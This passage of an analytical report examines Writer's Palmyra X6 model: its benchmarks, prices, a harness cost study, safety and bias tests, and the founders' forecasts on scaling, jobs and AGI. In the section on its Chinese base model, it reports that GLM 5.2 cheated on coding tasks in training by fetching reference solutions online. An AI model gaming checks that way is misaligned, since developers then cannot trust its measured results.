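| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 | $3 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 | $5 | $15 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.77 | $2.50 | $10 |

GLM 5.2 is missing from the list, though comparing X6 with it would best show what Writer added. GLM 5.2 was already a strong model. It scored 81 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a command line, against 85 for Opus 4.8, according to *GLM-5.2 crashes the coding frontier* (2026). It also cost less than X6, at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. X6 may be worth the higher price, but to show that, Writer would need to run the unmodified GLM 5.2 through the same nine tests.

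Du and colleagues report direct comparisons between X6 and its base model, GLM 5.2, only on truthfulness, political bias and safety. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong, X6 scored 80.6% and GLM 5.2 scored 81.5%, so the training did little harm to truthfulness but didn't improve it. In the report, X6 also ranks first of six models, with an average of 0.765 on six benchmarks that include public ones such as FinanceBench. That ranking is useful support for the launch claims, but Writer ran these tests too, and Du and colleagues warn that scores from different test software aren't comparable.

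The nine evaluations are internal, so outsiders can't rerun them. They appear to match the nine categories in *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026), a Writer study of 22 tasks in which X6's scores also average 0.87. Gemini 3.1 averages 0.80 in the study but 0.77 in the launch scores, so the launch scores may come from a different run. If the launch evaluations used a similar number of tasks, X6's lead of 0.01 over Opus is too small to be meaningful, because Ali and colleagues treat even a difference of 0.03 as a tie.

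That leaves price as X6's main advantage over Opus, and the size of that advantage is also uncertain. SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) lists Opus at $3 and $15, but those are Sonnet's prices in the press release, so this is probably a mix-up. A month before the launch, Alderson's *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)* (2026) put the price of output from Anthropic and OpenAI at $25 per million tokens. X6's output costs about a ninth as much as Opus's by Writer's figure and about a third as much by Alderson's.

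### The harness study

The harness is the software around a model that plans steps, calls tools and hands work to other agents. *The Harness Effect*, on which AlShikh is the last author, tests how much the harness matters. Ali and colleagues ran the 22 tasks on six models, first with Writer's old harness and then with its new one. On average, the cost per task fell 41%, from $0.21 to $0.12, and the median time fell 44%, from 48 to 27 seconds. Overall task completion rose only from 0.78 to 0.81.

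The saving comes mostly from sending less text. A simple agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so its bill grows much faster than the number of steps. If each of k steps adds m tokens, the repeated history adds up to

m × k(k − 1) / 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens, that comes to 45,000 tokens after 10 steps and 190,000 after 20. The new harness summarizes older steps, moves long tool outputs into files, and has sub-agents return short reports instead of everything they read. It also keeps the start of each prompt identical, because providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for text they have recently processed. The study's cost formula appears to leave out this discount, so the real saving could be larger.

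| Model | Cost per task, old harness | Cost per task, new harness | Average score, old harness | Average score, new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | $0.25 | $0.12 | 0.789 | 0.867 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.24 | $0.15 | 0.785 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 | $0.19 | $0.13 | 0.765 | 0.815 |
| GLM 5.1 | $0.21 | $0.11 | 0.752 | 0.780 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | $0.18 | $0.07 | 0.740 | 0.750 |
| Qwen 3.6 | $0.16 | $0.09 | 0.710 | 0.679 |

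When it launched X6, Writer advertised 52% lower cost, 48% more speed and 10% better quality for its agent "when paired with Palmyra X6". Those figures are the changes in X6's own results between the old harness and the new one, so they measure the gain from the new harness, not from switching to X6. With the old harness, X6 was the most expensive of the six models.

The dates reported for the X6 result are hard to reconcile, which makes it uncertain even as a measure of the harness. Ali and colleagues report that they ran the old harness once and froze the results on June 7, 2026, but Z.ai didn't release GLM 5.2 until the middle of that month. Writer may have had early access to GLM 5.2 or added X6's results later. It may also have tested a development version of X6 built on another model, in which case part of X6's improvement came from the change of model.

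The new harness made every model cheaper to run, but Qwen 3.6 performed worse overall, and the average score on a multi-step research task fell from 0.80 to 0.60 as the task's cost fell by 46%. Ali and colleagues blame the smaller models and recommend holding back the open-weight candidates until Writer fixes the problem. The result gives buyers who care about reliability a reason to test long research tasks separately, whatever the overall average is.

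They also argue that the harness affects cost more than the choice of model does. With the old harness, switching from the most expensive model to the cheapest saved 36%, less than the average saving from the new harness. But with the new one, switching from Sonnet to Gemini Flash saves 53%, so model choice still matters a great deal. Flash also has the highest average score per dollar. However, it completed only 45% of tasks that involved delegating to sub-agents, compared with 86% for X6, so X6 makes more sense for complex jobs than for simple ones.

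The study's token counts are probably incomplete. Ali and colleagues report an average of 8,800 tokens and $0.12 per task with the new harness. That is nearly $14 per million tokens, well above X6's price even for output, though agents' charges are mostly for input. At every step, the old harness sent the same 49-kilobyte prompt again, about 12,000 tokens, yet its average for a whole task was just 14,200. The percentage savings could still be right if the same thing is missing from both sides, but the absolute figures are too unreliable for budgeting. The study also compares only two harnesses, both from Writer, so it doesn't show that the new one is cheaper than a competitor's.

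### A Chinese model on American computers

Writer describes GLM 5.2 as the strongest open-weight model available, and The Next Web's *Writer bets on cheaper AI agents with Palmyra X6* notes that building on it keeps costs down. Other companies have made similar choices. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that model costs pushed the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, from about 50% to minus 50%, and that the margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on China's Kimi K3.

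According to VentureBeat's *Writer says its new Palmyra X6 model cuts AI agent costs*, Writer stresses that it runs X6 entirely on US infrastructure and that the model is separate from its original developers. Du and colleagues add that Writer made and stored all its training data in the United States and did all its training there. This is a good answer to any fear that Z.ai could see a customer's documents, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without contacting its maker.

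Where the model runs doesn't change what it learned from Z.ai, though. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM 5.2 cheated on coding tasks during training more often than its predecessor, for example by fetching reference solutions from the internet. Z.ai responded by blocking such attempts. Writer deliberately keeps X6 close to GLM 5.2, so X6 could inherit habits like this along with the useful skills.

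Writer tested X6 for political bias and found it the most even-handed of eight models on a *Washington Post* test, where it presented both sides in 80% of its answers. It also answered politically sensitive questions that two other Chinese models refused or blocked. But Du and colleagues limit their conclusions mainly to English and acknowledge that X6's answers about political leaders and topics vary by language, so a firm that publishes in several languages would need to check the model's answers in each.

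X6's safety score depends heavily on the instructions that Writer sends with every request. On FORTRESS, a set of 500 harmful prompts written by experts, X6 scored 67.0 with those instructions and 55.4 without them, while GLM 5.2, its base model, scored 58.4. The improvement comes from the instructions, not from Writer's training, and GLM 5.2 might gain as much from them. The political result also comes from X6 with these instructions. This is fine for customers who use X6 through Writer, as long as they don't assume that the model would behave the same way elsewhere.

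### Watermarks

On October 27, 2026, Writer (2026) announced invisible watermarks that differ from customer to customer, and presented them as a way for companies to control AI detection. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can recognize it. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) explains that systems on the EU market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply, while newer ones had to comply from the start. X6 came out on August 13, so if Writer offers it in the EU, its deadline may depend on whether it counts as a new system or an update to an existing one.

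Watermarking can cause trouble for the marketing teams that Writer serves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release that people wrote and Claude only tidied up could end up with an AI signature. A watermark can help trace a text's source but doesn't show whether the text is true.

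## Where AI is heading: AlShikh and May Habib compared

AlShikh, an engineer, mostly makes forecasts about models, while Habib, a chief executive, focuses more on the companies that use them. But they contradict each other on some points, including what rival developers spend their money on and whose jobs AI will replace.

### Better models instead of bigger ones

In November 2024, AlShikh wrote that larger models were bringing "increasingly marginal" gains at ever higher cost, and that the future lay in making models better instead of bigger. In January 2025, he added that public text might run out within five years and that energy and chips were also limits. He expected progress to come from "precision training and architectural innovation". In *Defying AI industry norms and putting people first* (Weaver, 2024), he says he doesn't need $100 billion and 5,000 people to build a model, and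 calls spending on that scale "more or less wasteful and reckless".

More specifically, he told Krietzberg that Writer's next models would have around 1,000 layers, up from about 300 in X 004, but only 1 to 4 billion parameters. His reason was that a model's skills depend on its depth, meaning its number of layers, while extra width mainly adds knowledge. Such models would be unusually deep and narrow. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, where d is the length of each token's vector. If 4 billion parameters were spread over 1,000 layers, each layer would have 4 million, so d would be about 580. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers and a d of 4,096. Writer's models would also be slow for their size, because layers have to run one after another.

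Writer's flagship models, X5 and X6, are both at least ten times the size AlShikh had in mind, even counting only the parameters active for any one token.

Habib agrees that building a good model doesn't require huge spending. In Runtime's *Writer's May Habib*, an interview at the HumanX conference in March 2025, she said DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for training models cheaply, had proved that "you don't need billions of dollars to do this". But she also said that the big developers had spent only two to three times as much on GPUs as Writer, and that they were spending their money on data and labelling.

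That ratio is hard to believe. Krietzberg cites an estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $3 billion on computing for training in 2024. For Habib to be right about OpenAI, Writer would have had to spend at least $1 billion on GPUs, about three times the $326 million it had raised. She may have been thinking of single training runs. Either way, her account conflicts with AlShikh's claim that rivals waste their money on hardware. If rivals mostly overspend on data, Writer's advantage has little to do with the size of its models.

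Habib also told Runtime that Writer didn't build on open-weight models because it could not answer a bank's questions about training data "if we don't know what's in the training data". Seventeen months later, Writer built X6 on an open-weight model, so customers can now ask the same question about X6.

### The claim to have invented synthetic data

Habib told Runtime, "We invented using synthetic data." In Masters of Scale's *How Writer is helping Fortune 500 companies become AI-forward*, she made the slightly weaker claim that Writer "got to synthetic data before anybody else".

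Neither is true of synthetic data in general. Her host, Rana el Kaliouby, said that her own earlier company, Affectiva, had generated synthetic people to train a drowsy-driver detector. In his January 2025 article, AlShikh credits generative adversarial networks, a technique from 2014, with revolutionizing the field.

Habib's claim doesn't hold for language models either. By 2016, researchers in machine translation, the founders' own former business, were training systems on sentences that other models had translated. In June 2023, Microsoft researchers described phi-1, a small coding model trained partly on textbooks written by GPT-3.5. The closest precedent is *Rephrasing the Web*, a paper that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Apple published in January 2024. They had a language model rewrite web pages more clearly and used the results for pretraining, which is very similar to how AlShikh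 says Writer trained X 004, released nine months later. Writer didn't invent training on model-written text, but it may have used the rewriting method privately before the paper appeared, and it was probably among the first companies to base a commercial flagship on it.

### Scaling since 2024

Diminishing returns were not a new discovery in 2024. Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls with the computing used for training, C, roughly like this:

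loss = floor + k × C^(−0.05)

With that exponent, ten times the computing removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes the same share of what is left. Returns had therefore always been diminishing, and the important question was whether the next increase was still worth its price.

When AlShikh wrote, many people thought scaling was not working. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalled headlines from late 2024 that scaling was dead, and the disappointment over OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 a few months later. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) made a similar observation about GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the largest known pretraining runs, but added that GPT-4.5 probably lacked effective reinforcement learning.

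Later figures show how much that mattered. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared pretraining loss with a general capability score. He is Anthropic's chief science officer. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
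| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, the bigger model, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. So AlShikh was right that a bigger model was not the best route at the time. But he had not singled out the method that worked best, and overall progress didn't slow down. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best models' scores on its capability index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

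Progress in pretraining then sped up again. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, calculates that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token was rising by 2% a year and is now rising by 17%.

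This is strong evidence against a ceiling on pretraining, but it doesn't settle whether the gains came from bigger models or better ones. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests both, saying that two years of research reached OpenAI's models at once and that the company then made long-delayed increases in computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the break is a measurement artefact, though he doubts this. Capability indices also show no matching break, so a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls doesn't mean a sevenfold change in the speed of AI progress. METR is trying to explain this mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

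Kaplan's account of Anthropic is more favorable to AlShikh. Kaplan says that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But 10^26 operations is still about 200 times what $700,000 would have bought for X 004, and would cost about $140 million at the same rates. A reply in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26.

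Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and this is where AlShikh's argument is weakest. He treats better methods as a substitute for computing, but developers need computing to find them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Writer's spending is consistent with this, since most of its computing budget for X5 seems to have gone on work other than the final run.

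Patel and Han (2026) measured AlShikh's two favoured sources of progress, data and architecture, separately. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained small models on the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by 3.7. This supports AlShikh's emphasis on clean data more than his emphasis on architecture. But the largest of these runs used about 50,000 times less computing than X 004's budget would buy, and Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in big models. They didn't test synthetic data. They also argue that the main benefit of new designs was to make larger training runs possible. If so, building better models is not really an alternative to building bigger ones.

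The founders' joint claim that a capable model need not cost billions is better supported. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls to about a sixth each year. Over two years it would fall by a factor of 36, reducing X 004's training cost from $700,000 to about $20,000. But large developers get the same savings and can spend them on stronger models, so a small company can cheaply reach last year's level and still fall further behind the leaders.

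### A million tokens of context

When X5 came out in April 2025, AlShikh said in Amazon's press release that models with context windows below 1 million tokens would "quickly become irrelevant for business-critical use cases". Writer made 1 million tokens the minimum context window for its future models. On the same day, though, Amazon's cloud service also began selling X4, which has a context window of 128,000 tokens.

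Some business tasks do need long context windows. Habib told This Week in Fintech about an insurer that has to process 700 patient files an hour, each about 700 pages long. At 500 words a page, one file is roughly 450,000 tokens, which would fit in X5's window but not X4's.

But a model that can take in a long text can't necessarily use it. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a model has to find a particular one of eight identical requests hidden in a very long conversation. X5 scored 19.1%, which the press release calls impressive. If the test counts correct picks, guessing among the eight would score 12.5%.

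Better software also reduces the need for long windows. Writer's new harness, for example, condenses an agent's history. Even without condensing, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each step would need 1,000 steps to fill a million-token window. The longest examples in X6's post-training had 65,536 tokens, about a fifteenth of AlShikh's minimum. A million-token window is useful for a huge insurance file, but it makes little sense to require one for every important task.

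### More tokens at the same cost

In August 2026, AlShikh said in Writer's announcement of X6 that firms want token use "to explode", because it means people are adopting AI, but they "need costs to flatten".

On a flat budget, the number of tasks can grow only as the cost of each task falls. The 41% average saving from Writer's new harness allows 1.7 times as many tasks, and the 52% saving with X6 allows 2.1 times as many. These gains are welcome but not an explosion, since running ten times as many tasks would require a 90% cut in the cost of each.

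Tokens are also a poor measure of adoption, because an inefficient agent uses more of them for the same job. The same announcement offers customers alerts and limits on token spending, and quotes an analyst at the research firm IDC who says three-quarters of organizations see excessive AI spending as a major risk. These customers presumably want more finished work and would be happy to get it with fewer tokens.

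### General intelligence and supervision

Both founders define very advanced AI in business terms. AlShikh told Krietzberg in late 2024 that he expected "enterprise AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by 2026, meaning a system that delivers completed work instead of text that someone has to finish. He set a higher bar for AGI in the interview with Weaver, defining it as systems that can organize and assemble themselves correctly every time, at scale, under the supervision of other AI systems. "AGI doesn't mean God," Habib told Runtime. "It means super, super good." She also said that companies would "very soon" have superintelligence, which she defined as technology that knows more than any one person but remains controllable.

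The modest version of AlShikh's forecast has largely come true, since agents now complete some office tasks. The stricter version has not come true, at least at Writer, where the six models in the harness study averaged a task-completion score of 0.81. Habib's definition is easier to meet, because a system could know more than any employee and still fail at an employee's routine tasks.

AlShikh expects AI to supervise AI, even though Palmyra failed at grading itself. In the World Economic Forum's *How to rebuild the enterprise for the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), Habib says that manual oversight might work for five agents but not for five hundred, so she too must expect software to do much of the checking. Unlike AlShikh, she specifies that only people may make some decisions, and she also calls for audit trails and limits on what agents can access.

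In these interviews and articles, neither founder discusses catastrophic risks from AI, and AlShikh comments on regulation only when discussing synthetic data, where he says following strict rules is essential.

### Jobs and organizations

AlShikh thinks managers' jobs are most at risk because they are the most expensive. He told Krietzberg that automating lower-level tasks means "you're not saving anything at scale", whereas shareholders would love to save a chief executive's "$20 million bonus per quarter". He expects his own job to disappear, or at least change dramatically.

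His arithmetic is doubtful. A bonus of that size comes to $80 million a year, enough for 1,000 employees who cost $80,000 each, and many large firms have tens of thousands of employees. Habib's examples also count against his claim. She told This Week in Fintech that an insurer automating its claims might be "switching off a 400 person operation" in the Philippines.

Even so, Habib rejects the idea that AI will destroy jobs on a massive scale. She said in the same interview that most organizations could use today's technology to do their current work with 10% of the headcount, and that the other 90% of people would find new work. She told Masters of Scale that asking employees to adopt AI that will replace them is like "getting turkeys to vote for Thanksgiving". As a success story, she described health-care groups of 300 to 500 people that kept everyone and set out to double their business.

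But if a company needs only 10% of its staff for its present work, doubling that work would occupy only 20%. It would have to do ten times its present work to keep everybody busy. Some companies could grow that fast by taking customers from competitors, but the competitors would then need fewer people. Habib accepts that firms may not replace everyone who leaves. If 10% of employees left each year and a firm replaced none of them, it would be 41% smaller after five years without any layoffs.

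Her advice about motivation is more convincing. Employees know the undocumented exceptions an agent has to handle, and they have little reason to share them if doing so means losing their jobs.

Habib (2026) writes in *Leading through the agentic revolution* that companies have promoted people for managing complexity, and that they should now remove layers of management, give one person responsibility for each outcome and let people move sideways in their careers. AlShikh predicts much the same change for managers, but describes it as a cost saving.

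How fast this will happen is less clear. Habib told This Week in Fintech that companies that don't rebuild their core operations around AI won't survive the next decade. The description of an October 2025 podcast, Inspired with Alexa von Tobel's *May Habib on Building Writer into a $2B+ Enterprise AI Platform* (2025), says the episode covers her view of "why work in 2030 will be unrecognizable", but also mentions forces that will make it so "in 30 years". The later date fits her own evidence better. In her 2026 article she cites a McKinsey figure that 62% of enterprises are running AI pilots and only 10% have scaled them up. She also described an asset manager that had automated its fund reporting but still had to move a 300-person manual process to the new system.

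AlShikh and Habib have different jobs and worry about different risks. AlShikh worries about models that absorb harmful or unverified information. Habib worries that AI will "quietly scale inequity". She says it is disrupting women's jobs more often than men's, and one executive told her that the men on a team were experimenting with agents while the women waited for instructions. She gives no source for her figures on disruption, and one executive's impression is weak evidence. But the risk follows from her forecast that companies will reward people for how much they get done with agents. If they do, early access to agents will affect who gets ahead.
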